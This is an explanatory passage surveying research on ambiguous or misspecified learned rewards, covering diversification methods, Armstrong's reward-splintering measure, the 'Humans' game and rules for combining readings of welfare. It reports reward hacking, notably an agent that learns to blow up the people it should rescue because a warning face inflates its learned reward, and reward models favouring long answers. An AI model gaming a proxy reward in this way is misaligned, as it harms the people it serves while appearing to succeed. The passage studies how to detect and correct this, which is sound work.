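In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) examined DivDis and D-BAT, a similar method that trains networks one at a time and rewards each for disagreeing with the earlier ones on unlabelled data. They assumed that someone would always pick the best reading afterwards, so any failure meant the method had not found a good reading.

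The two methods worked best with different unlabelled data. DivDis did best when the misleading feature matched the correct answer on half of the unlabelled examples, and D-BAT did best when it never matched. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the data differed from these conditions. In HappyFaces, the ideal data for D-BAT would be unlabelled images in which every word contradicted the face. A designer would need to know roughly how often smiles and feelings conflict before choosing a method to separate them.

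The choice of network also affected accuracy, which fell by up to 20 points when the second-best combination of network design and earlier training was used instead of the best. No single network was best on both of the main datasets, and the best network changed with the unlabelled data. In one experiment with D-BAT, a simple network scored 89.2% and the more elaborate ResNet18 scored 56.7%. With the same training set but different unlabelled data, they scored 55.4% and 77.0%.

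Adding more readings did not solve these problems on the bird photographs. When Benoit and colleagues increased the number of readings from two to five, D-BAT stayed at 57.1% and DivDis stayed between 48% and 52%. With as many as 64 heads, DivDis got worse. Lee and colleagues had earlier found that 20 heads could cover the possible straight-line boundaries in a simple two-dimensional task.

They also proved that variety alone guarantees very little. For n unlabelled examples with two possible labels, there can be 2n − 1 readings such that no two agree on more than half of the examples, and yet none gets more than half right. Take two photographs, neither of which shows a happy person:

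| | First photograph | Second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Unhappy | Unhappy |
| Reading A | Happy | Unhappy |
| Reading B | Unhappy | Happy |
| Reading C | Happy | Happy |

No two readings label both photographs the same way, and none labels both correctly. In practice, DivDis works when the network already tends to find sensible features. Yudkowsky described the same dependence on inductive bias, but with DivDis only one of several readings needs to be sensible.

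### Readings that no head finds

Even simple images can have hundreds of features. Suppose every training image shows two handwritten digits side by side, and both are zeros or both are ones. A label could depend on the left digit, the right digit, the roundness of either digit, the amount of ink, whether there is a closed loop in some part of the image, or any combination of these. A network with two heads might separate the left digit from the right, or ink from roundness.

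The four possible meanings of "happy" in the table of clips are yes-or-no features, which have 16 combinations. The labels for the bride and the commuter settle two of these, leaving 14 open, so 2¹⁴ = 16,384 different rules fit the labels. Most are absurd, but some sensible ones combine features. For example, someone might hold that a person is happy only if they feel good and their situation is good for them. If one head specialised in feelings and another in approval, neither would represent that rule.

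A head also cannot learn a distinction that is absent from its data. A silent 14-second clip might show a smile without much joy, but it cannot show whether someone is satisfied with their life. It also could not show whether a patient with an electrode in her brain enjoys the current or merely craves it. DivDis might separate smiles from words perfectly and still not alert the designers that people can want something without liking it.

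*GEAR* (2025), a framework for evaluating sets of hypotheses, measures variety by counting how many different predictions a set makes for each input and averaging the counts. The score is close to 1 for near-duplicates and equals the number of hypotheses if they all make different predictions on every input. The four readings in the table of clips score 1.6 out of a possible 2, because there are only two possible answers for each clip. A designer could use the score to discover that several heads had learned the same thing, though a high score does not mean that any of them is right.

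Training usually cannot maximise a count of disagreements directly, so the losses that make models disagree are themselves proxies. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that two earlier losses of this kind are not "Bayes consistent", meaning that minimising them does not guarantee the greatest possible disagreement. Those losses came from work on estimating how often a model will be wrong in new conditions, but a loss designed to separate readings of happiness could have the same flaw.

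*Diversify and Conquer* (2025) uses disagreement for a more modest purpose, to detect examples that do not belong to any category a system has learned. Its heads learn different biases from the unlabelled data, and the system treats an example as an outlier when their predictions differ widely. If one head called the looping brain happy and another did not, a system could recognise the case as unfamiliar even if neither head had learned the correct reading of the label.

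## Detecting that a learned reward has become ambiguous, and correcting it

Two interpretations of happiness can disagree about many cases without affecting what a system should do. A companion robot deciding whether to fetch a man's reading glasses doesn't need to know whether happiness is a feeling or a judgement about one's life. Armstrong has proposed a measure of reward splintering that ignores such harmless disagreements. It counts only what a system would have to give up because no single course of action is best under every interpretation.

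### Measuring the conflict between readings

The measure first gives each candidate reading a weight. If R is the reward recorded in the training labels and r is a candidate reward function, the weight is the candidate's fit:

f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r))

Here d(r, R) is the distance between the candidate's scores and the labels on the training examples, and c(r) is the candidate's complexity. The fit falls as either of them rises. This table applies the formula to Armstrong's customer survey, using invented numbers:

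| Candidate reading | Distance d | Complexity c | Fit f |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer clicks "happy" | 0 | 1 | 0.37 |
| The customer smiles | 0.5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| The customer clicks "happy" before a certain date, or "disappointed" after it | 0 | 6 | 0.002 |

The reading with the date matches every label but gets almost no weight because it is complex. Arbitrary readings, like the one that reverses when a blockchain reaches a certain length, therefore have little influence on the result.

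The next step is to find m(r), the highest expected score on r that the system could achieve if it cared about nothing else. The measure is then

Σ f(r) m(r) − m(Σ f(r) r)

The first part is the weighted sum of the best scores attainable on each reading separately. The second part is the best score that a single policy (a rule for choosing actions) can achieve on the weighted mixture of all the readings.

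The result is never negative. The policy that is best for the mixture can't score higher on any reading than the best policy for that reading, so its weighted total can't exceed the total in the first part. The measure is zero only when one policy is the best available on every reading.

Suppose a robot looks after a retired man and gives equal weight to two readings of his happiness, how cheerful he feels and how good his friendships are. It might have some of these policies available:

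| Policy | Cheerfulness | Friendship | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: tell him jokes all day | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| B: take him to every meeting of a club he finds dull | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| C: host a weekly card game | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| D: help his oldest friend move in next door | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If only A and B are available, the best score on each reading is 10, but no single policy averages more than 5.5, which leaves a gap of 4.5. Adding the card game reduces the gap to 10 − 8 = 2. If the friend is willing to move, the gap is zero, and the robot can help him move without deciding which reading is correct.

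The gap depends on what the system can do as well as on the readings. If the robot could only fetch the man's glasses, and doing so scored 5 on both readings, the gap would be zero. It would jump to 4.5 when the robot learned to carry out A and B, even though neither reading had changed. The same thing happens when the system trained on videos of happy people learns to synthesise footage. A system would need to recalculate the gap whenever it gained a new ability, preferably before using it.

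Armstrong suggests that a system should conclude that its reward has splintered significantly once the gap passes some threshold. He does not say how to set the threshold, and a gap of 2 could be trivial or serious depending on what a point of happiness represents. The calculation also requires finding the best policy for every plausible reading of the reward, which only a very capable system could do.

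A separate measure is still useful because ordinary learning doesn't show when a goal needs attention. Armstrong gives the example of an idealised reasoner that considers every possible theory and updates their probabilities as evidence arrives. It would move smoothly from classical physics to quantum mechanics, with nothing to indicate that a goal defined in classical terms had become unclear.

One of his readers compared the gap to a person feeling torn, and changes in a system's model to feeling surprised or confused. If a human assistant felt torn about what to do, people would want them to slow down and ask for help, so it makes sense to want the same from a machine.

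### The "Humans" game

In 2026 Armstrong tested a simpler way to detect and correct a mistaken reward, using a small computer game called "Humans". People fleeing danger enter the screen from the left, and the player saves them by getting them off the right-hand side. Obstacles block their way, and they soon die if they can't get out. The player has two commands:

- **Drill** makes the person furthest to the right drill through the obstacle in front of them. The command takes a moment to recharge. The best strategy is to drill each time someone reaches an obstacle, but pressing the key constantly works almost as well.
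- **Explode** blows up the person furthest to the right. This clears nearby obstacles but also kills anyone close by. A large yellow frowning face then appears, to show the player that this was a mistake.

The true reward is the number of people saved. A yellow bar at the top of the screen grows with each rescue.

A human player first demonstrated the game by drilling through the obstacles, and each rescue was marked in the recordings as an increase in reward. A neural network learned to recognise these increases from the ten frames before and the ten frames after each rescue. It identified rescues almost perfectly in recordings it had not been trained on.

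The network had mostly learned to detect the growing yellow bar, which is a much simpler pattern than a person walking off the screen. Armstrong showed this with artificial images that showed only one or the other. The learned reward responded far more often to the growing bar than to the rescue. Tests on ordinary recordings could not have revealed the problem, because the bar grew whenever someone was rescued.

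Armstrong then had an agent play the game to maximise the learned reward. The frowning face, meant as a warning to human players, covered the score bar with a large patch of yellow, which produced a higher learned reward than an actual rescue. The agent learned to press the explode key as fast as it could and killed everyone. When Armstrong retrained the network several times, the face triggered the reward in every run, while the explosion itself did so only in some.

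### Noticing the error and relearning the reward

The method checks for errors by comparing the scenes that score highest in the agent's own play with the rewarded scenes in the demonstrations. The agent's highest-scoring scenes are worth checking because, as *Value generalisation theory of change* argues, an optimising system searches unusual, extreme cases of its goal, where a high score is most likely to come without the intended result.

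The two sets of scenes were bound to differ somewhat, so Armstrong included a baseline. He split each set into game levels 0–9 and 10–19, which gave four groups of about 400 images. A classifier learned to tell the agent's scenes from the demonstrated ones during its first pass through the data, but learning to tell the earlier levels from the later ones took longer. The agent's scenes of explosions and frowning faces therefore differed more from the demonstrated rescues than the earlier levels did from the later ones.

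At this point the agent could have shown both kinds of scene to a person and asked whether both deserved a high reward. Armstrong wanted to see how far the agent could get without help, so the network relearned the reward from the original demonstrations, with the agent's high-scoring scenes added as examples of low reward. This produced an alternative reward for the case where the first version was wrong.

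An agent trained on this corrected reward pressed the drill key constantly and saved nearly everyone. The classifier could not easily distinguish the agent's high-scoring scenes from the demonstrated ones. Armstrong takes this as a reason to trust the corrected reward over the original.

An agent that is still unsure could combine the two rewards. Armstrong tried several combinations:

| Reward the agent maximised | Result |
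|---|---|
| Original learned reward | Killed everyone |
| Corrected reward | Saved nearly everyone |
| The lower of the two, judged moment by moment or over a whole game | Saved nearly everyone |
| Average in which the corrected reward counts double | Almost as good |
| Equal average | In between, with unstable training |
| Average in which the original reward counts double | Disastrous |

Averaging was unstable because one reward is for killing people and the other is for saving them. Taking the lower of the two rewards worked, which is encouraging, but this depended on the agent already having one good reward among its candidates.

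The agent recovered good behaviour from labelled images and a comparison between two sets of scenes, without being told which features mattered or even that the images showed people. That is impressive for such simple tools. But the test that favoured the corrected reward was partly circular. The corrected reward was trained to give low scores to the scenes that looked least like the demonstrations, so the scenes it scored highly were likely to resemble the demonstrations. The test could still have failed if the new agent had found a different way to exploit the reward, but it did not find one.

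### Removing a hack without learning the concept

One of Armstrong's readers copied the code and used two kinds of altered image to check what the corrected reward had learned. In the *bar-only* test, the bar grows but nobody is saved, so a reward that tracked rescues would be 0. In the *frozen-bar* test, someone is saved but the bar does not move, so the same reward would be 1.

| Change to the training examples | Bar-only score | Frozen-bar score |
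|---|---|---|
| Add the agent's high-scoring scenes as negative examples | 0.578 before, 0.597 after | Near 0 before and after |
| Add rescues with a frozen bar as positive examples | 0.516 before, 0.191 after | Near 0 before, higher after |

The negative examples had repaired the agent's behaviour but barely changed its concept of a rescue. It still treated the growing bar as what counted. The number of negative examples made no difference, from none up to the 720 Armstrong had used. The reader's explanation is that the negative examples came from real play, in which nobody is ever saved without the bar growing, so they could teach the network to reject the frowning face but not to separate a rescue from the bar.

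The positive examples were *counterfactual*, showing something that never happens in the game. The reader redrew images of real rescues so that the bar stayed still, and labelled them as rewarded. As few as 40 of these images moved both scores in the right direction on levels the network had not trained on. The bar-only score fell even though no bar-only image had appeared as a negative example.

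Some simple algebra shows how this can happen, and why it matters for happiness. Suppose a robot's reward is

a × smile + b × contentment

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. In its training examples, the happy people all smile and feel content, and the unhappy people do neither. The labels then require only that a + b = 1. Suppose that training settles on a = 1 and b = 0, so the robot cares only about smiles, and that it later discovers an electrode that makes people smile while they feel nothing.

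Its designers could label those scenes 0. This might reduce a to 0, but the system could also keep a = 1 and learn a separate penalty for electrodes. It would then stop using electrodes but still optimize only for smiles, so it might switch to a drug with the same effect. The designers would have to identify each new method as it appeared.

They could instead show the system a contented woman whose facial muscles are frozen, and label her 1. She isn't smiling, so her score must come entirely from contentment, which means b = 1. Because a + b is still 1, a must be 0. The electrode smiles would then score 0, even without being labeled. But a system could also fit the new label by learning a special bonus for frozen faces, so one example may not be enough. The network in the game seems to have learned something more general, but its bar-only score fell only part of the way to 0.

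Counterfactual examples, like the randomly placed coins in CoinRun, need someone who knows which features to separate. Armstrong's agent detected the frowning faces without that knowledge, but the reader knew that the bar was the problem and could redraw it. Even designers who knew that craving and enjoyment can diverge would find it hard to show this on video.

### Other methods of repair

Language model researchers use a similar approach. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a *reward model* learns to predict which answers people prefer and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. Reward models tend to favour long answers because they treat length as a sign of quality. Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, generate pairs of answers designed to separate content quality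 from wordiness, and train the reward model on them.

Pairs like these can also reveal a bias before anyone tries to correct it. The strength of a reward model's bias toward an attribute A is the average difference in reward between answers that have A and similar answers without it. A designer could test a wellbeing assistant on pairs of diary entries that describe the same day, where only one entry ends with "I'm so happy!" If the assistant consistently scored that entry much higher, it would be relying heavily on what people say about their mood. Whether this is a mistake depends on how much that sentence reveals about the writer's day.

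*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the existing proxy reward and adds a correction learned from human preferences. People compare pairs of *trajectories*, which are records of what an agent did. The training method keeps the correction close to zero where the proxy already ranks a pair as people do, so that it doesn't damage a reward that works.

When the proxy ranks two behaviours in the wrong order, there are two ways to fix it. Suppose the proxy gives 8 points to a robot that coaxes a smile out of a grieving man and 3 points to one that sits with him while he cries. If people prefer the second robot, the correction could raise its score above 8 or lower the first robot's score below 3. The method favours lowering the score of the behaviour people rejected, but less strongly as training continues, in case its assumptions about the proxy are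 wrong.

Favouring negative corrections is a sensible way to stop bad behaviour quickly. But the results from the "Humans" game suggest that the system might learn to avoid coaxing smiles out of grieving people without learning what is good about sitting with them. The two methods differ considerably, though. People's comparisons can include cases that the agent would never have labelled correctly by itself, and the relaxed preference allows positive corrections later.

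*Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that makes smaller repairs. One part searches for situations that the reward may have scored wrongly, then searches more closely around any flaw it finds. Another part checks the suspected flaws. The system then designs a correction limited to the region around the flaw, and accepts it only if it preserves the expert behaviour that the designers want to keep. For happiness, this test could check that a patch to stop rewarding forced smiles had not lowered the score of an ordinary birthday party.

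In the main experiments, which used simulated robots, the check flagged a highly rewarded state if any of its measurements fell outside the range seen in the demonstrations. This would often miss splintering. Suppose smiles and contentment each range from 0 to 10 in the examples, and every person has the same score for both. Someone with a smile of 10 and a contentment of 0 makes the reward ambiguous, but the check would not flag them because both scores are within range. Armstrong's classifier takes whole images as input, so it could in principle detect an unfamiliar combination of familiar features.

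### What detectors get wrong

An unfamiliar scene may be an improvement. When Armstrong's agent found high-scoring scenes unlike the demonstrations, it could have discovered a clever way to save more people. His correction labels all such scenes as bad, so an agent that had learned to save everyone through a tunnel might unlearn it. Similarly, if a system's examples of happiness all came from people with good hearing, it might mistake a deaf woman's delight at her first conversation in sign language for an error. Treating her delight as a negative example would teach the system to ignore or even prevent it.

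A mistaken reward can also produce scenes that look familiar. The corrected reward in the "Humans" game passed the classifier's test because its high-scoring scenes resembled the demonstrations, but it still relied on the score bar. This did no harm only because the agent had no other way to make the bar grow. A system that relied on smiles could pass the same test for years, then fail once it gained a new way to produce them.

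Armstrong's agent also discovered the explosions by causing them. That is acceptable in a game, but a system responsible for real people would first have to find its high-scoring scenes in a simulation. The simulation would need to represent whatever was wrong with those scenes.

Machine-learning researchers have developed many measures of uncertainty that could be used to detect ambiguity in a learned reward. One of Armstrong's readers thought these measures were good at suppressing failures of all kinds, but warned that they wouldn't catch every dangerous situation. Armstrong replied that detection is a matter of degree, and that he is more interested in how a system could deal with an ambiguity by itself.

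A system that detects an unfamiliar situation still has to work out which features of it matter. *Value generalisation 2* treats this as a separate skill, which people exercise by instinct, and illustrates it with a story about Plato and Diogenes. Plato is said to have defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes responded by holding up a plucked chicken. Onlookers could see that it was a chicken, but Armstrong described the scene to Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, as a man gripping a small pale fellow by the neck and arguing that he was too stupid to be human. The model replied that the fellow was clearly human, pointed out the resemblance to the story, and suggested using a chicken instead.

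One reader objected that the test was unfair because the onlookers saw a bird, while the model received only a few misleading words. That is a good reason not to infer much about the model's understanding of humans from a single trial. But the model could have questioned the description or asked for more detail, as people often do when an account seems odd. Systems that look after people will often depend on accounts written by someone else, who may have left out the most important fact.

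The splintering measure has the same weakness, because it can compare only readings that the system can express. Suppose a care home's records describe a resident as calm, sleeping well and free of complaints. If they leave out that she is heavily sedated, and the system has no other way to find out, a reading that rewards calm and one that rewards a wakeful, contented life may give her the same high score. The measure would then be zero and would not prompt the system to ask anyone about her.

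## Combining several readings of welfare into one goal

If a system detects that its readings of happiness conflict, and nobody is available to choose between them or the people it asks don't know which is right, it needs a rule for acting on all of them at once. Armstrong proposes a *conservative mix*, a combined goal that does not badly neglect any plausible reading. Several rules could produce such a mix, and they give sharply different results even on a very simple problem.

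### Six rules and one unit of resources

Suppose the system trained on videos of happy people has one unit of resources. It spends a share x on making people happy and the rest on making videos of happy people. Videos are cheap, so the same resources earn a thousand times as many points:

- Happy people: R₁ = x
- Videos of happy people: R₂ = 1000(1 − x)

In the table below, wᵢ is the weight of reading i, Rᵢ* is the best score the system could achieve on that reading alone, and k is a positive number the designer chooses.

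| Rule | What the system does | What the rule protects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Maximises Σ wᵢRᵢ | The total score |
| Sum of logarithms | Maximises Σ wᵢ log Rᵢ | Every reading from a score near zero |
| Worst case (maximin) | Maximises the lowest Rᵢ | The reading with the lowest score |
| Smoothed worst case | Maximises −(1/k) log Σ exp(−kRᵢ) | Mainly the lowest score, but the others count a little |
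| Minimax regret | Minimises the largest Rᵢ* − Rᵢ | The reading that falls furthest short of its own best |
| Pareto efficiency | Rejects an outcome if another is better on one reading and at least as good on the rest | Against waste |

Maximizing an equally weighted sum puts all resources into videos, because moving resources from people to videos gains 1,000 points for every point lost.

The sum of logarithms depends on log x + log(1 − x) + log 1000. The last term is the same for every split, so it doesn't affect which split is best. The sum of the other two is largest when x is ½. If the weights are unequal, each reading gets a share equal to its weight.

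The worst-case rule raises the lower score until the two are equal. This happens when x = 1000(1 − x), so people get 1000/1001, or about 0.999. The rule gives more to people only because making them happy takes more resources than making videos. If videos took more resources instead, the rule would give 0.999 to videos. The smoothed version gives people 0.992 when k is 1. It approaches the worst-case answer as k grows, but gives everything to videos if k is below about 0.007.

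Minimax regret chooses the split that minimizes the largest shortfall of any score from its best possible value. The shortfall is 1 − x for people and 1000x for videos, so the rule picks x = 1/1001, where the shortfalls are equal. The two rules therefore recommend nearly opposite splits, although both sound cautious.

Pareto efficiency rules out leaving resources unused. It permits every split that uses them all, including the two extremes.

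Dividing the video score by 1,000 gives both readings a maximum of 1, which changes several of the answers:

| Rule | People's share, original scores | People's share, rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0 | Any split |
| Sum of logarithms | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Worst case | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| Smoothed worst case (k = 1) | 0.992 | 0.5 |
| Minimax regret | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Pareto efficiency | Any split | Any split |

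After rescaling, if the weights are equal, the weighted sum is 1 for every split, so a tiny difference in weights would allocate everything to one side. Only the sum of logarithms gives a definite answer that does not depend on the units.

### Why compromise might cost little

Armstrong bases his case for mixing on diminishing returns. On AXRP, he points out that how many human lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth is undefined for anyone who hasn't worked it out, but most of the answers people might give would lead to a world with both art and living people. He also thinks a vast range of trade-offs between liberty and freedom from pain would produce very good worlds.

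If happiness and videos both have diminishing returns, a compromise sacrifices less on each reading. For example, if their scores are √x and √(1 − x) rather than x and 1 − x, an even split achieves 71% of the maximum on each reading instead of 50%.

Armstrong also explains when an uncompromising choice is reasonable. Suppose a robot earns a point for each turn it spends in the left square under one reading, or in the right square under another. If it thinks the left reading is 50.1% likely, the weighted sum keeps it on the left forever. Armstrong defends this because moving back and forth wastes turns, and someone who did not yet know which reading would turn out likelier should accept the policy in advance. But if each extra turn in a square is worth even slightly less than the one before, the best policy keeps returning to both squares forever. He thinks human values have similar diminishing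 returns, so a universe with twice as much friendship but no fun would be worse than one with both.

One reader replied that the exact shape of diminishing returns is hard to infer, and that readings whose returns diminish slowly will dominate an average. For example, if happiness scores √x but videos still score 1 − x, maximizing the equally weighted sum gives people only a quarter. The sum of logarithms reduces this problem by imposing diminishing returns on every reading. Armstrong offers this sum as an example to build on, and calls conservative combination "more a placeholder than a full method".

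### Bargaining between readings

Philosophers have studied a similar rule for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the theories as if they were parties to a negotiation. They use a solution that the mathematician John Nash devised for bargaining between people, which maximises

Π (uᵢ − dᵢ)^pᵢ

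Here uᵢ is an option's score on theory i, pᵢ is the probability that the theory is true, and dᵢ is the score at the *disagreement point*, the outcome if the parties fail to agree. Maximising this product is the same as maximising Σ pᵢ log(uᵢ − dᵢ). Armstrong's sum of logarithms is therefore a Nash bargain in which every reading scores zero at the disagreement point.

This rule can justify dividing resources. If a donor is torn between a poverty charity and an animal charity, it can give each a share that matches its probability, whereas a weighted sum would usually give everything to one. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the rule ranks a weighted coin toss for the whole sum equally with this split, because it takes the logarithm of each theory's average score. A system using this version could toss a coin between happy people and videos. Its designers could prevent this by taking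 the logarithm of each possible outcome's score before averaging, since the toss could lead to a score of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity.

The rule's result can also depend on whether a system makes decisions separately or together. Suppose a man's pleasure depends mainly on where he lives and his life satisfaction mainly on what work he does, but the two readings disagree at least slightly about both choices. If the system considers the choices together, it can pick the home that gives him more pleasure and the job that gives him more life satisfaction. If it considers them separately, it may toss a coin for each and end up with neither. Partly for this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of the weighted sum.

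Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, are more favourable. They give each theory a share of the resources equal to its probability and let imaginary representatives of the theories trade. If no trade would benefit everyone, each representative uses its own share. In the video example, two equally likely readings would again get half each. The result does not depend on the units in which each theory measures value, so a theory cannot dominate the decision just by assigning enormous numbers.

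They also show why dividing resources isn't enough. In one of their cases, ten giraffes are in one flooding mineshaft and 20 canaries are in another. Using all the bricks to block one shaft saves the animals in it, but dividing the bricks between the shafts kills the animals in both. Blocking neither saves six giraffes and 12 canaries, which may be a better compromise than either rescue. Carrying out half of a plan doesn't always achieve half the benefit, and that is true of many plans for a person's life. Someone who spends half of every week in each of two cities may have no close friends in either.

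### When there are too many readings

One of Armstrong's readers objected that a detailed model of the world contains exponentially many readings, so happy people would get an exponentially small weight. The sum of logarithms shows how bad this could be. Suppose the system adds n extra readings, each with the same weight as the right one and each needing its own resources. The right reading then gets

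x = 1/(n + 1)

People get half of the resources with one extra reading, a tenth with nine, and a thousandth with 999. Twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations, so if each combination counted as a reading, people would get less than a millionth. The worst-case rule gives the same shares if every reading has a maximum of 1.

The damage is smaller if the extra readings are variants of one another. For example, nine readings might all reward videos of happy people, each at a different resolution. If they share a total weight of ½, the sum of logarithms still gives people half. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this property clone independence. It requires someone to divide the weight among the variants instead of giving each a full share.

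Happy people would also score well on many of the extra readings. If four of the nine extras reward the same spending as the right reading, and the other five need separate resources, then x rises from a tenth to a half. Armstrong expects something like this, because readings that fit examples of human happiness tend to have a lot in common. He also compares the growing number of readings to the atoms in a room, which physicists can describe statistically without tracking each one. The comparison helps only if the typical reading is acceptable, because averaging many bad readings would not produce a good one.

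A small share might also be enough if the total is very large. A thousandth of a galaxy's resources could presumably keep everyone on Earth very comfortable, but the same share of a care home's budget would be too little to pay for lunch.

### When readings are opposed

Making paperclips is the standard example of a worthless goal in AI safety, but Armstrong thinks it would be easy to combine with human flourishing, because a system with enough resources could produce plenty of both. A goal that values extreme suffering is much worse. He accepts that conservative mixes do not really work when two goals are strictly opposed.

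Suppose h measures how happy people are, from 0 to 1, and the two readings score h and 1 − h. The mathematics matches the rescaled video example, so the sum of logarithms and the worst-case rule both choose h = ½. In the video example, that compromise produced some happy people and some videos, but here it leaves everyone only half as happy as they could be. If the system instead measured gains from the current level of happiness, every gain on one reading would be a loss on the other, so it would never make anyone happier.

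Opposed readings can still agree about something else. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor who is equally unsure whether creating more people is good or bad. She can spend shares f on a fertility charity, c on a contraception charity and m on malaria nets. The two theories score her choice as follows:

- More people is better: 10f − 10c + 3m
- Fewer people is better: −10f + 10c + 3m

Splitting the money between the fertility and contraception charities scores zero on both theories, because their effects cancel out. The bargaining rule recommends spending it all on malaria nets, which scores 3 on both.

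A system caring for a widower might face a similar choice. If his grief is part of a good life on one reading of welfare and suffering to remove on another, the system could treat his insomnia and leave the grief alone. It would still have to decide whether to offer him a drug that would end the grief.

In Armstrong's view, a system can ignore an opposed reading that has no evidence behind it, such as the goal that reverses when a blockchain reaches a certain length. It has to consider both readings of grief, because thoughtful people openly hold each of them.

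### Scales and reference points

A designer who wants to use a weighted sum can rescale each reading so that its worst available option scores 0 and its best scores 1. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that this makes the result depend on options nobody would choose. In their example, a grant-maker gives equal weight to two theories, one that counts all species and one that counts only humans:

| Grant | All species | Humans only |
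|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor families | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a local disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

Without the rat experiment, eradicating the disease wins, with a rescaled total of 1.4 against 1 for each of the others. Adding the experiment shrinks the gaps between the other grants on the all-species scale. Cash then scores 1.86 and eradication 1.83, so a proposal that both theories reject has changed the winner. Setting the scale using only Pareto-efficient options prevents this.

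Worst-case rules also need a zero point, as researchers found when they applied one to robots. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that a robot should treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence of what she meant. They assume that a designer is likelier to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward the proxy earns in training)

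The number β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot inverts this formula with Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible true reward. If the training maps contain only grass, dirt and targets, the proxy gives no information about lava, so rewards that penalise lava are as likely as rewards that ignore it.

The robot then draws a sample of possible rewards and picks the route with the highest worst-case score across them. Maximising the average would ignore the uncertainty, because it gives the same plan as treating the average reward as certain. In the experiments, the cautious robot usually avoided lava that its designer had forgotten to mention. In another test, two sensors gave matching readings throughout training, but on the new map one sensor identified some squares as the target while the other identified them as grass. The cautious robot went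 to a target that both sensors identified. A system that had learned about happiness from smiles and reports would similarly look for people who both smiled and said they were happy.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that this rule can give a different answer when nothing has changed except the zero points. Suppose a robot is planning a man's evening:

| Plan | Cheerfulness | Friendship |
|---|---|---|
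| Invite the neighbours to dinner | 6 | 9 |
| Visit his oldest friend | 5 | 10 |

The worst-case rule chooses dinner, whose lower score is 6. If the designer subtracts 5 from every cheerfulness score and 10 from every friendship score, the visit scores 0 and 0, dinner scores 1 and −1, and the rule chooses the visit instead.

They tested three reference points: the robot's starting state, the average conditions in training, and the other routes it could have taken. The training average worked best, which they attribute to the training and test maps being similar. Using the starting state makes a robot stay where it is when it is very unsure, which would suit a contented person better than someone in pain.

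Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a reference that could suit both. Their *baseline value* is the expected value if nobody deploys the system, so it includes whatever people would have done for themselves. A patient who is already recovering would have a rising baseline, so a system would get no credit for the recovery. Their *orthogonal value* is the expected value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want, such as a random arrangement of the world. They measure how catastrophic a system is by how far it falls from the baseline towards this lower value.

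These two values could also set a scale for each reading, with the orthogonal value at 0 and the baseline at 1. The scale would break down for a reading like "yellow pixels", on which the present world may score no better than a random one, because dividing by a gap close to zero would greatly inflate the scores. But people have long arranged the world to suit themselves, apparently without regard to yellow pixels, so the small gap would be a useful warning about that reading.

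### One absurd reading can control the worst case

The worst-case rule ignores how likely each reading is. Suppose a system adds a third reading, "yellow pixels", to "happy people" and "videos", and gives it a weight of one in a million. If each reading has a maximum score of 1 and needs its own resources, the sum of logarithms gives pixels about a millionth of the resources, while the worst-case rule gives them a third. If the pixel reading could never score above 0.001, the worst-case rule would give it 99.8%. A reading that always scored −5 would be worse still, because the rule would rate every plan equally.

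Taking the lower of two rewards worked in Armstrong's "Humans" game, but with many candidates the rule needs some limit on which readings count. *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derived a way to train agents on the worst reward when the true one is uncertain. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, limit the candidates to rewards that have a chosen correlation, r, with the proxy under a *reference policy*, a familiar way of behaving. After they standardise the scores, the worst-case problem reduces to maximising

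rP − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)

P is the average proxy reward, and D measures how far the system's behaviour departs from the reference policy. If r is 1, the penalty disappears and the system maximises only the proxy reward. If r is 0.6, a modest plan with P = 2 and D = 4.25 scores 0.8, while an extreme plan with P = 5 and D = 125 scores −5. A system rewarded for smiles would therefore choose a slightly better birthday party over surgery that fixed everyone's face in a grin.

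The rule can still be too cautious, because a reward may correlate with the proxy in familiar situations and be arbitrarily bad elsewhere. Liu, Sun and Zheng therefore also tried a version that considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They tested their methods in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, glucose monitoring and tomato watering, and in training a language model. Their agents did better on worst-case rewards than agents trained with an earlier method that penalised unfamiliar behaviour, and stayed competitive on the true reward.

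The restriction to known features lost some of its advantage when the true reward depended on features missing from training, as it would with a newly splintered goal. Someone also has to choose r. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each setting and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose monitoring. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how well smiles correlate with welfare. Having many readings was not enough by itself in the language model test, where an *ensemble*, which combines several separately trained reward models, brought only a limited improvement.

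### Training on the situations with most regret

Regret can also help earlier, while a system is still learning its goal. The minimax-regret rule in the video example compares readings. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, instead assume one true goal and compare situations. An agent's regret in a situation θ is

G(π; θ) = best possible score in θ − score of policy π in θ

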